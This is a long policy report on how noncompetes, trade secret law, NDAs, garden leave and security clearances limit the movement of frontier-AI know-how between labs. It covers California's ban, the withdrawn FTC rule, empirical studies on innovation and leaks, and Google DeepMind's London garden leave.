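# Employment law and the spread of dangerous AI know-how when staff change labs

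## What AI researchers take to a new job, and the five tools that limit it

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They recruit heavily from one another, and a researcher who moves takes along some understanding of how the old lab builds its models. Much of that is ordinary professional experience, but some of it could help a careless or hostile developer build a dangerous system. Five legal tools, all older than the frontier labs, limit what a departing researcher can pass on, or how soon: noncompetes, trade secret law, confidentiality agreements, garden leave and security clearances.

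Many AI researchers changed labs in 2026. In June Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team at the startup Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Within days of Shazeer's departure, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found the startup Discovery Loop.

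Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that number had fallen to about two. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

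A lab that hires very fast can lose many people and still have a high ratio, so the ratios show who is winning the hiring contest but are a poor guide to how far knowledge is spreading. Where people go is a better guide, and three in five of those who left DeepMind went straight to one of three large competitors. Their knowledge has also become harder to get in other ways. In 2025 DeepMind tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI work, so a researcher who moves during an embargo knows things that rivals cannot yet read.

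### Weights, training secrets and know-how

The most valuable thing anyone could take from a lab is a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the file containing the weights of one of today's leading models is probably several terabytes, so smuggling it out is difficult but possible. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A thief with the weights does not need the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training the model. Running it still requires AI chips with enough memory to hold it and engineers who can operate them, but no training data.

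Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that someone with stolen weights could also remove the model's safeguards, and would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push companies to deploy models safely.

Training secrets are the unpublished methods, data recipes and settings that make a model better or cheaper to train. Toner calls them algorithmic secrets and includes model design, the sequence of training steps and new research ideas. Such a secret is often only a few sentences long, sometimes one. It can leave in a document, a piece of code or a chat message, and Toner notes that it frequently leaves in a researcher's head. To make much use of it, the new employer also needs a large computing cluster, a dataset and a team able to turn the recipe into a trained model. Datasets and chip designs are also valuable secrets,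 although a stolen chip design has limited use without access to the most advanced factories, which are overwhelmingly run by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the value of training secrets in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. On the trend Aschenbrenner used, better methods raise the efficiency of computing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. A lab two years ahead in methods would then get as much from one chip as a rival gets from ten, and a lab four years ahead as much as a rival gets from a hundred. By comparison, Aschenbrenner estimated that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. The calculation holds only if the rival discovers none of the methods independently. Toner warns against assuming this, because Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative"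 and it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that their progress comes from theft alone.

Tacit know-how is the skill and judgement that people cannot return when they leave a job. Axios describes the most coveted researchers as people who know which ideas to pursue, have run enormous experiments and can persuade other sought-after scientists to join them. This knowledge is most useful where the computing power, data and colleagues are already in place, so a researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another can use it at once. A small group with few chips would gain much less from the same person.

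In practice, it is hard to separate secrets from skills. A researcher who remembers the exact settings of a training run takes a training secret to the new job even without copying any files. Another may only sense that a certain approach will fail, possibly because of the old employer's failed experiments, and could not easily say which ones.

### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. No confirmed case seems to have come to light since, and none of the known thefts from AI companies that Toner listed for the Senate in April 2026 involved weights. Thefts may still have happened without becoming public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab may never notice, and a lab that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting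 that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

In 2023 an intruder reached OpenAI's internal messaging channels and extracted details of how the company develops its technology. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a Google employee, copied large volumes of the company's confidential material, much of it about its AI chips, and was convicted in January 2026. In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading labs. Only Ding worked for the company that lost the material, so rules about departing employees could have applied only to that case.

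Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. This requires no hiring or break-in, so even perfect control over departing staff would not prevent it. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese firms used more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation.

### The five tools

A noncompete is a term in an employment contract that bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. The employer enforces it by asking a court for an injunction, an order that forbids the new job. Whether the court grants one depends heavily on the jurisdiction, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce almost all noncompetes.

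Trade secret law applies whether or not the employee has signed anything. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. The owner can sue for damages or an injunction, as xAI and Apple have done in suits against OpenAI, and in serious cases US prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

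In a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, the employee promises to keep specified information confidential. It can cover material that would not qualify as a trade secret, and it usually continues after the job ends, but it leaves the employee free to join a rival. The employer enforces it by suing for breach of contract. Some employers add a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism reveals no secret.

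Under garden leave, the employer keeps paying a departing employee who does no work and may not yet join a rival. The employment contract provides for this, often through a long notice period, and a court can hold the employee to it. Each month of delay costs the employer another month's pay, and in return the employee's knowledge of current projects goes out of date.

Before giving someone access to classified information, a government investigates them and decides whether to grant a security clearance. People without clearance may not see the material, and anyone who discloses it without authority risks prosecution, even after leaving the job. These rules cover only information the government has classified. A lab's training secrets are mostly private commercial property, so a clearance does not by itself stop a researcher from taking them to another company.

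### Commercial harm and proliferation

Employers use the first four of these tools mainly to protect themselves from commercial harm, meaning the money or position they lose when a rival catches up. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, regardless of who profits or loses. A departure can cause either or both.

Suppose a researcher takes an efficient training method from one frontier lab to another with equally strong models and equally good safeguards. The first lab may lose a lot of money, and competition between the two may speed up, but the number of companies able to build a dangerous system stays the same. If a lab instead publishes the weights of a highly capable model, it has no claim under a noncompete, an NDA or trade secret law, because nobody has wronged it. Yet users can remove the model's safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues explain, and no one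 can recall the copies.

The remedies have the same bias. An owner sues only if it thinks a suit is worth bringing, and it may prefer to avoid publicity or settle for a payment. A settlement can satisfy both companies and still leave the knowledge with the new employer. An early injunction does more to prevent spread, if the owner finds out in time. But with criminal prosecution and clearances, a government decides when to act and can do so to protect public safety.

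Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat proliferation as a danger in its own right. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours building the capacity to halt frontier AI development, they list catastrophic misuse by "malicious or incautious actors" as one of four core risks. They rate that risk high if governments leave AI companies largely alone and low if the US government takes over development in a national project. But they call the national project unacceptably dangerous because it scores badly on the risks of war and loss of control over the AI. In their view, keeping knowledge in few hands reduces the danger of misuse but leaves others, including the danger from what those few people build.

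### The case for treating lab knowledge as a security matter

Aschenbrenner argues that if the labs are right that they will soon build systems of decisive military importance, their secrets deserve the protection that states give to weapons designs. Model weights would need that protection by the time such systems exist, but training secrets need it years earlier, because researchers work out the key methods long before anyone trains the final model. In 2024 he thought a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do China little good without the methods used to train it. A stolen model that could do AI research would be more useful, because the thief could use it to develop more advanced models. In 2026 Toner told the Senate that frontier companies increasingly rely on their own models to automate their work, which suggests that models able to do AI research are getting closer.

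Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, and that a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million. He suggested distinguishing the general idea of a breakthrough, which many employees may know, from the details needed to implement it, which perhaps only dozens need. A lab could vet and closely monitor those dozens. He argued that only government has the powers needed to protect secrets from the most capable states, using measures that include security clearances and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". No lab will accept the friction alone, because a security rule that slows research by 10% hurts a company whose competitors ignore it, even if the country would be better off with every lab following it.

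Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the public record does not settle whether it happened. Chinese developers have followed the American ones closely, but Toner attributes this to a mixture of their own research, distillation and other legitimate and illegitimate means. Aschenbrenner's aim is also narrower than preventing proliferation. He worries mainly that the United States will lose its lead, which would leave less time to make powerful systems safe. He hardly considers researchers who move from a cautious American lab to a reckless American one.

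Toner brought a more limited version to Congress at a House hearing in May 2025 (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, 2025). Toner said national security depends on both protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies and understanding what those companies are building, and argued that these interests need not conflict because they mostly concern different information. Weights, training methods, datasets and hardware designs should stay secret. Governments and the public most need to see test results, the goals that developers train models to pursue, safety practices and the companies' internal use of AI. Employees who raise concerns also need whistleblower protection. Where the categories overlap, a company can inform the government through secure channels or let an auditor work in its offices under an NDA. Toner also suggested making it legally easier for labs to vet and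 monitor staff.

Other participants doubted that disclosure could be so safe. The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, said that promises to protect disclosed secrets had historically not been kept. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, warned that a government database describing how companies guard their weights would become a target list for spies. His objection is strong for security arrangements but much weaker for safety test results, which would not help anyone steal or rebuild a model. Toner later testified that the companies already store all this information on systems that spies can attack, so the government's security should be compared with theirs, which is also imperfect.

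## Noncompetes, California's ban on them, and the evidence on innovation

A noncompete applies regardless of what the departing employee knows. The employer does not have to show that anyone copied a file or plans to reveal a secret, and the restriction covers tacit know-how that no confidentiality agreement could list. In principle, this makes noncompetes one of the strongest checks on the movement of knowledge between labs. But judges have distrusted them for centuries, and most US frontier labs cannot rely on them because California refuses to enforce them.

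### What makes a noncompete enforceable

In states without a statute on noncompetes, courts apply a test of reasonableness that goes back to Mitchel v. Reynolds, an English case of 1711. Under this test, according to *Ban Noncompete Agreements Nationwide* (Griswold, 2026), a policy brief for the think tank American Compass, a noncompete may impose only the burden needed to achieve a legitimate purpose, and it must not cause the employee undue hardship or injure the public.

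Protecting trade secrets and other confidential information counts as a legitimate purpose for a noncompete in 43 states and the District of Columbia, according to *Noncompete Agreements, Innovation, and National Security*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Fifteen states also accept protecting an employer's spending on training. A wish to avoid competition does not count. A frontier lab could readily show a legitimate interest in restricting a researcher who designs its training runs, but would struggle to show one for an office manager.

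A court then considers how long the bar lasts, where it applies and what work it covers. Six months or a year is easier to defend than three years, and a short bar still has some effect because AI advances so quickly. If methods improve as fast as Aschenbrenner estimated, the methods a researcher brings to a rival after twelve months are about a third as efficient as the old lab's latest. Geographic limits are harder to set because frontier labs compete worldwide. A bar limited to one city would achieve nothing, but a nationwide bar may leave the researcher with no comparable job in the country. A clause covering all work with AI would probably be too broad, while one covering only the training of large general-purpose models might survive. Judges in some states narrow an excessive clause and enforce what remains (known as blue-pencilling), so employers there have little reason to write narrow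 clauses.

Courts applying the test weigh the employer's business, the employee's livelihood and the public's interest in services and competition. The result does not normally depend on whether the new employer handles dangerous technology with care. The old employer also decides whether to sue, so a lab could enforce a noncompete against someone who joins a careful rival and waive it for someone who joins a reckless one.

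### California's rule and what it means for the labs

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, voids every contract that restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Its main exceptions let the buyer of a business hold the seller to a noncompete, and let partners agree not to compete with one another when a partnership ends. Some federal judges later read into it another exception for narrow restraints that left the employee free to do most work in the field.

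The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in the accounting firm's Los Angeles office, had signed an agreement that barred him for eighteen months from doing the same kind of work for clients he had recently served, and for a year from soliciting the office's other clients. He could still have joined any accounting firm in the state, but the court held the restraint void because the legislature had written no exception for narrow or reasonable restraints. The court expressly left open whether an employer may restrain competition when necessary to protect trade secrets.

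Two statutes that took effect in January 2024 went further. Assembly Bill 1076 wrote the Edwards reading into the code and made it unlawful to put a noncompete in an employment contract. Employers had until February 14, 2024 to tell affected current and former staff that their clauses were void. Senate Bill 699 makes a void noncompete unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it, and bars employers from trying to enforce one even if the old job was outside California. The employee can sue for damages, an injunction and lawyers' fees. As written, the statute protects an engineer who signs a noncompete in Boston and later takes a job in San Francisco.

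Courts outside California need not follow its ban. In DraftKings v. Hermalyn (2024), the federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order enforcing a one-year noncompete under Massachusetts law against a betting-company executive who had joined a rival in Los Angeles. *Banning Noncompete Agreements to Create Competitive Job Markets* (Lemley and Lobel, 2021) describes how, when an employee moves between states with different rules, each side hurries to file in the state whose law favours it, and judges have tried to stop courts in the other state from applying that state's policy. A researcher who moves to a California lab from a state that enforces noncompetes therefore still runs some risk of having one enforced.

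The law is much clearer for researchers already in California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, and none of them can use a noncompete to stop a California employee from resigning and starting at another the next day. A lab that buys a startup can still hold founders who sell it their shares to a noncompete, but not the engineers it hires along with them. Google DeepMind's researchers in London work under UK law, which lets employers put departing staff on long periods of paid leave.

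The labs have to rely instead on pay, NDAs and trade secret law. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection.

California's rule also lets people leave a lab they consider careless. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, having left partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. A court-enforced one-year noncompete would have delayed them.

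In 2021 Lemley and Lobel reported that California employers put noncompetes into contracts at about the same rate as employers elsewhere, although the clauses were void. Employees who did not know the clauses were void could be deterred from moving. California responded in 2024 by adding notices and a right to sue, which make it riskier for a lab to use such clauses to discourage employees from leaving.

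### The federal ban that never took effect

In January 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, proposed a nationwide rule similar to California's. It received over 26,000 public comments and issued the final rule in May 2024, according to the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026. The rule classed noncompetes as an unfair method of competition, which section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits, and would have barred employers from making new ones with workers from September 4, 2024.

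Courts intervened first. On August 15 a federal court in Florida blocked enforcement against the company that had sued there. On August 20 a federal court in Texas blocked the rule nationwide in a suit by the tax-services firm Ryan. According to Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025), the Texas judge found that the FTC had likely exceeded its authority. Republican commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak had made the same objection when they dissented from the rule. Ferguson later became chairman, and in September 2025 the commission voted 3 to 1 to drop its appeals. It deleted the rule from the federal code in February 2026.

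The FTC can still act against individual employers. Ferguson, whom Griswold quotes, argues that antitrust law already prohibits unreasonable noncompetes and that a steady run of cases will show employers which ones are unlawful. The agency began with Gateway Pet Memorial Services, whose noncompetes covered drivers who transport dead pets for cremation. In September 2025 it also sent warning letters to large healthcare employers and staffing firms, according to Foley & Lardner's *Five Takeaways From the FTC's Decision to Abandon the Noncompete Rule*. Ferguson's test is whether a restriction goes further than the employer's legitimate interests require. A clause for senior AI researchers would be much easier to defend under that test than one for drivers.

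Congress has not passed a law restricting noncompetes. The Workforce Mobility Act, sponsored by senators of both parties, would ban almost all of them, while an earlier bill, the Freedom to Compete Act, would have protected only lower-paid workers. State law therefore decides most cases. In February 2026 Griswold counted four states with complete bans: California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma. Nine others and the District of Columbia barred noncompetes below an income threshold, and 25 more had some other statutory limit. The remaining twelve relied on the common-law test.

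Washington State has since joined the states with near-total bans, and after California it matters most to the AI industry because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Bans Nearly All Noncompete Agreements* (2026) calls it the seventh such state, a count that includes Montana and Wyoming. The governor signed the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) in March. When it takes effect on June 30, 2027, all noncompetes covering Washington workers will be void, including existing ones, and employers may not threaten to use them. Some arrangements that make departing workers repay or forfeit money may also count as noncompetes.

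Until that date, the old rule still applies, and it voids noncompetes only for employees who earn less than $126,858.83 in 2026 (National Law Review, *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape*, 2026). Senior AI researchers earn far more. A suit filed before that date can also continue under the old rule, so an employer in Seattle has until the summer of 2027 to go to court over a departing researcher.

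### The case for noncompetes and the case for a national ban

Andrei Iancu, Kirti Gupta and Christopher Borges wrote the CSIS commentary while the FTC's ban was still a proposal. They would give up noncompetes in fast food and similar work but keep them in high technology. They argue that firms invest more in research and training when employees cannot take the results straight to a competitor. They also think trade secret law is too slow to replace noncompetes, because a suit takes years and costs millions of dollars. In their view, a noncompete prevents disclosure, while a trade secret owner sues only after the secret is out.

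The CSIS writers build their national security argument on this. China recruits skilled workers from US companies with offers that those companies cannot match. The writers see noncompetes as a complement to export controls, because together the two hold back knowledge as well as goods. Their main example is the chip industry, where much of the value lies in manufacturing skill that employees carry with them. Chinese companies hired several hundred experienced engineers from TSMC within a few years, and in 2021 Taiwan prosecuted more than 40 people for revealing chip secrets after Chinese firms had hired them.

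That example is better evidence that departing staff can spread sensitive know-how than that noncompetes would prevent it. The Taiwanese prosecutions were for revealing secrets, which is an offence with or without a noncompete. The American chip industry also grew largely in Silicon Valley, where state law had voided noncompetes since 1872.

Griswold, by contrast, argues that Congress should ban noncompetes nationwide, except where someone sells a business or leaves a partnership. The argument is based on wages and new firms. One study Griswold cites found that enforceable noncompetes lower hourly wages by 4%. After Hawaii banned the clauses for technology workers in 2015, the number of technology establishments there rose by more than 10%. According to Lemley and Lobel, moves between employers in the sector rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Griswold accepts that employers have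 real secrets to protect but thinks NDAs, agreements not to solicit clients or colleagues, and trade secret suits are enough to protect them.

The two sides disagree on three factual questions: whether noncompetes increase innovation, whether they protect secrets that an NDA would not, and whether they keep know-how from people who would misuse it. Economists have studied the first two questions directly.

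### Stronger enforcement, fewer patents

Simply comparing states would mislead, because innovative firms may choose states whose laws suit them, and California differs from Massachusetts in many ways besides its law on noncompetes. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) instead studied what happened when a state changed its rules. Their paper, *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, is a draft of the one they later published in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*. They used an index that scores each state's law on seven questions, weights the answers and rescales the total to run from 0 (noncompetes are hardly enforceable) to 1 (very enforceable). Between 1991 and 2016 they found 26 usable changes, mostly from court rulings, of which 17 made enforcement easier and nine made it harder.

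For each change in a state's noncompete law, the paper compared corporate patenting in that state with patenting in states that had not recently changed their law. The estimated effect on patents after five years is exp(β × ΔX) − 1, where ΔX is the change in the index and β is the estimated coefficient. In the draft, an average strengthening moved the index by 0.09 and cut patenting by 13%. A move from the median state, at 0.59, to the strictest, at 0.80, would cut it by about 28%. Both figures imply a β of roughly −1.55.

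The published estimate for an average change is a fall of about 14%. In their own summary for the magazine *ProMarket*, Reinmuth and Rockall add the following effects, mostly measured after five years:

| What they measured | Change after an average strengthening |
|---|---|
| Corporate patents | −14% |
| Patents weighted by novelty | −21% |
| Patents in young, fast-moving fields | −32% |
| Patents in older fields | −13% |
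| Patents of firms with venture capital | −23% |
| Share of inventors who change employer | −31% |
| Productivity of listed companies | −6% |

In 2004 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled in Lake Land v. Columber that an employer could require existing staff to sign a noncompete in return for nothing more than continued employment. Previously the employer had to offer something more, such as a raise. Rockall explained in an interview with Smith (2026), *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas*, that patenting in Ohio then fell relative to a "synthetic" Ohio, a weighted mixture of states whose law had not changed. Moves by inventors between Ohio firms also dropped sharply. Among inventors of business software, moves within the state fell well below moves across its borders, which is consistent with noncompetes being the cause, since they generally apply within a limited area.

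Other studies have similar findings. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that stricter enforcement leads firms to spend more on research but produces fewer patents. The CSIS argument is therefore right about the incentive to invest, but the loss from reduced movement outweighs it. An older study by Marx, Strumsky and Fleming examined Michigan's 1985 repeal of its ban on noncompetes, which was apparently unintended. After the repeal, inventors there changed jobs less often relative to inventors in other states, and the fall was largest among those whose skills were specific to one firm.

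Patents are an especially imperfect measure for AI labs. A company that can enforce noncompetes might patent less because it can keep secrets more easily. Reinmuth and Rockall looked for this by comparing patents on processes, which a firm can hide, with patents on products, which it cannot hide once they are on sale. The mix barely changed, so secrecy probably does not explain the result. But a frontier lab's training secrets never appear in patents, so a study of patents up to 2016 cannot show how noncompetes would affect them. The 26 changes also do not show what would happen if California abandoned its 150-year-old rule. Reinmuth and Rockall limit their conclusion to current levels of enforcement and allow that some level might do more good than harm.

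The mechanism behind the fall in patents is the most useful result for proliferation. Inventors changed employers less often, and firms began to cite their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less. New business formation hardly changed, so a shortage of startups does not explain the fall. Reinmuth and Rockall write that inventors who move take with them knowledge of how a system really works, which ideas colleagues tried and dropped, and what failed in the lab. A frontier researcher takes the same sort of knowledge to a rival. If the mechanism holds in AI, an enforceable noncompete would slow the spread of know-how by the same means that make it bad for innovation. It would also slow the spread of safety techniques.

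### Whether noncompetes keep secrets

Leaks are difficult to study because firms seldom learn of them. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) report a preregistered experiment that let them observe leaks. They ran it in 2023 with two investment firms, which they call Firm A and Firm B.

Firm A offered 13,851 freelance recruiters short contracts to review eight résumés from applicants for a finance job, paying either $25 or $60 an hour for up to one hour. Every contract included an NDA. The firm randomly assigned some recruiters a contract with no noncompete and others a contract with a six-month, nationwide noncompete on page seven, where it had always placed the clause. The rest received the same noncompete on the first page, where it required a separate signature.

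About four weeks after a recruiter finished the task, Firm B offered the recruiter paid work finding candidates for a similar post. The recruiter could look for new people or forward Firm A's résumés, which the researchers had slightly reworded to make them recognisable. About four weeks later, Firm A sent a reminder of the recruiter's obligations, as many employers do after someone leaves, and Firm B repeated its interest. Firm A had agreed beforehand never to sue anyone.

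Before the reminder, the noncompetes had no detectable effect on whether recruiters worked for Firm B. After it, recruiters whose offer had included the clause on page seven were 52% less likely to work for Firm B than those without a noncompete, and recruiters who had seen it on page one were 36% less likely. The effects were similar in states where the clause had no legal force, which supports Lemley and Lobel's point about void clauses. Half of those who opened the contract with the clause on page seven had spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. Noncompetes also reduced recruiters' combined earnings from the two firms, by 12% when the clause was on page seven and 17% when it was on page one.

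Noncompetes did not measurably reduce leaks in the study by Cowgill and colleagues. About 4% of the recruiters who completed Firm A's task passed at least one of its résumés to Firm B, and the rate was much the same with and without a noncompete, both before and after the reminder. Experts the researchers surveyed expected far more leaking and expected noncompetes to reduce it. The researchers conclude that an NDA alone protected the secrets as well as an NDA with a noncompete. This undercuts the main ground on which courts enforce noncompetes, which is that employers need them to protect secrets.

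The researchers say they can rule out even small effects on leaking. That is true in percentage points, but the leak rate was so low that a large proportional effect could go unnoticed. Before the reminder, recruiters who signed the prominent clause had an estimated leak rate 0.8 points higher than that of recruiters without a noncompete, with a standard error of 1.2 points, on a base of about 3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 points lower to 3.2 points higher, so the clause could have cut leaking by nearly half. This uncertainty hardly matters for résumés, but a single leaked training secret may be enough to help a hostile developer.

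The secrets were also easy to keep. Forwarding a résumé is a deliberate act that breaks an NDA, and an honest person can decline to do it. Tacit know-how is harder to hold back, because a researcher may use it without noticing. Cowgill and colleagues accept that their results may apply less well to secrets other than résumés and client lists. They also object that a noncompete restricts all of a worker's skills along with the secrets. For someone worried about proliferation, that is the reason to want one, since an NDA cannot stop researchers from using know-how without realizing it.

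### Hiring in AI, and the security argument

Evidence on AI workers suggests that they take know-how with them when they change employers. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace the movement of AI workers among over 16,000 US companies. They estimated how a firm's output depends on its own inputs and on the AI investments of the firms it hired from. After adjusting for the size of each workforce, they found that hiring AI workers raised productivity two to three times as much as hiring comparable workers in traditional information technology.

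The gains came mainly from hiring workers who had been at companies with few layers of management and rapid experimentation. Workers from more rigid companies brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that experimental firms produce generalists whose knowledge transfers more easily. If so, researchers from frontier labs, where much of the work is running experiments, may be among those who bring the most knowledge to a new employer.

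Wang and colleagues use state noncompete law only to check their results. Firms that hire many AI workers may be more productive for other reasons, so the researchers looked for differences in hiring that have an outside cause. One such cause is state enforcement of noncompetes, which affects how easily people can move, and the results held when they used it. But the study does not compare the spread of AI knowledge in strict and lenient states, so it cannot show how much a noncompete would slow that spread. Most of the companies studied used AI in their business and did not build frontier models.

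No study measures the spread of dangerous capability, so the security part of the CSIS argument remains untested. Existing studies measure patents, job changes, pay, productivity and forwarded résumés. In those data, a researcher's move from one careful lab to another counts the same as a move to a reckless lab, and a hire by a foreign state's laboratory may not appear at all. Noncompetes are also weak against recruitment from abroad, because a US judge's order has little force against someone who has already left the country.

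A national ban would change little for the labs in California, which already do without noncompetes. It would matter more in states such as New York and Massachusetts. Griswold argues for the ban without considering dangerous know-how. The alternatives Griswold lists protect secrets that an employer can identify, or clients and colleagues whom a departing employee might approach. None of them delays a researcher's move to a rival when the researcher's value is judgement and experience. An employer that wants such a delay without a noncompete has to keep the researcher on the payroll for that period.

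## Garden leave at Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind pays some departing researchers in London to stay away from its rivals for months. Business Insider reported the practice in April 2025 from interviews with former employees, and other outlets repeated the account. TechSpot reported that people working on projects such as Gemini often faced six-month restrictions and that some senior researchers had year-long agreements. The length also depended on how long people had worked at the company and how important they were to it, and DeepMind kept paying their salaries, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests".

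The complaints had become public on March 26, when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who was by then a vice president of AI at Microsoft, posted a message to DeepMind staff on X. He wrote that every week one of them contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape notice periods and noncompetes. He called the contracts an abuse of power and urged people not to sign them, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). De Freitas had an interest in the matter because Microsoft recruits the same researchers. But former employees made similar complaints to Business Insider. Some had missed out on jobs at startups that would not wait for them, and others had considered moving to California, where noncompetes are unenforceable.

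The leave terms do not seem to have changed since. In November 2026, during a dispute over a lifelong ban on criticising the company, Google said that new hires would no longer face restrictions after leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), but the promise appears to cover only that ban. By December DeepMind was also considering amending existing contracts, but Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) mentions only the ban on criticism.

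### Notice periods and restrictions after employment

English law distinguishes between noncompetes and garden leave, though the 2025 reports use the terms almost interchangeably. The distinction determines who gets paid and what a new statute might change.

A researcher on garden leave has resigned but remains an employee until the notice period ends. The employer owes salary and benefits throughout, and the researcher still owes the employer loyalty and normally may not work for anyone else. A noncompete takes effect only after the employment ends. English law does not require the employer to pay the researcher during that period, although the contract may, and the researcher can take any job the clause does not cover. A researcher on garden leave would usually need DeepMind's consent to join a university or a government safety institute, but one under a noncompete probably would not, because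 neither competes with Google.

English courts will not order people to go back to work, but they may forbid them to work for a rival while they still owe notice. In Evening Standard v Henderson (1987), the Court of Appeal barred a newspaper's production manager from working for a new competitor during his year's notice, which the newspaper had promised to keep paying him for. An employer may also need a contract term that lets it send the employee home. In William Hill v Tucker (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce garden leave against a senior dealer at a betting company, partly because he needed to practise his skills and his contract gave the company no right to withhold work. An AI researcher could also argue that they need to practise their skills, so a lab that wants garden leave should write it into the contract.

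An employer can put a researcher on garden leave and then enforce a noncompete. Six months' notice spent on garden leave, followed by a six-month noncompete, would keep the researcher away from rivals for a year, but the law would guarantee pay only for the first six months. Press accounts do not make clear how DeepMind divides its periods between the two. Many English contracts subtract time on garden leave from the noncompete that follows, because a judge may otherwise find the total too long.

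### How English courts judge a restraint

A noncompete is unenforceable in England unless the employer shows that it is reasonable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). The modern test comes from Nordenfelt v Maxim Nordenfelt (1894), in which the House of Lords asked whether a restraint was reasonable both between the parties and in the public interest.

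The employer first has to identify something it is entitled to protect, such as trade secrets or relationships with clients. In Herbert Morris v Saxelby (1916), the House of Lords refused to enforce a seven-year restriction on an engineer working in his trade, because an employer has no claim on the general skill and knowledge that an employee gains at work. On that principle, DeepMind could not justify a noncompete on the basis of a researcher's judgement about which experiments will work.

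In practice the clause still keeps a researcher's judgement from a rival. The same person holds both the secrets and the skill, and a former employer can rarely find out what someone says in a rival's meetings, so courts accept that a short bar on joining the rival may be the only workable way to protect the secrets. Dyson v Pellerey (2016) is probably the closest precedent for a researcher leaving Gemini for OpenAI. The Court of Appeal upheld an injunction that stopped an engineer who knew about Dyson's secret electric car project from joining Tesla.

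The restraint must also go no further than the interest requires. The Department for Business and Trade says courts are likely to enforce a clause longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, so DeepMind's longest reported period is at the limit of what a court would normally allow. Judges assess whether the clause was reasonable when the parties signed it. If part of a clause goes too far, they can sometimes delete that part and enforce the rest. In Tillman v Egon Zehnder (2019), the Supreme Court deleted wording that would have stopped a recruitment executive from owning even a few shares in a competitor, and enforced the rest of the six-month noncompete.

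A researcher might argue that a year-long clause outlasts the value of most AI secrets. Few are likely to make this argument in court, because the loser of an English case generally pays the winner's legal costs. In an official survey, about half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce such a clause.

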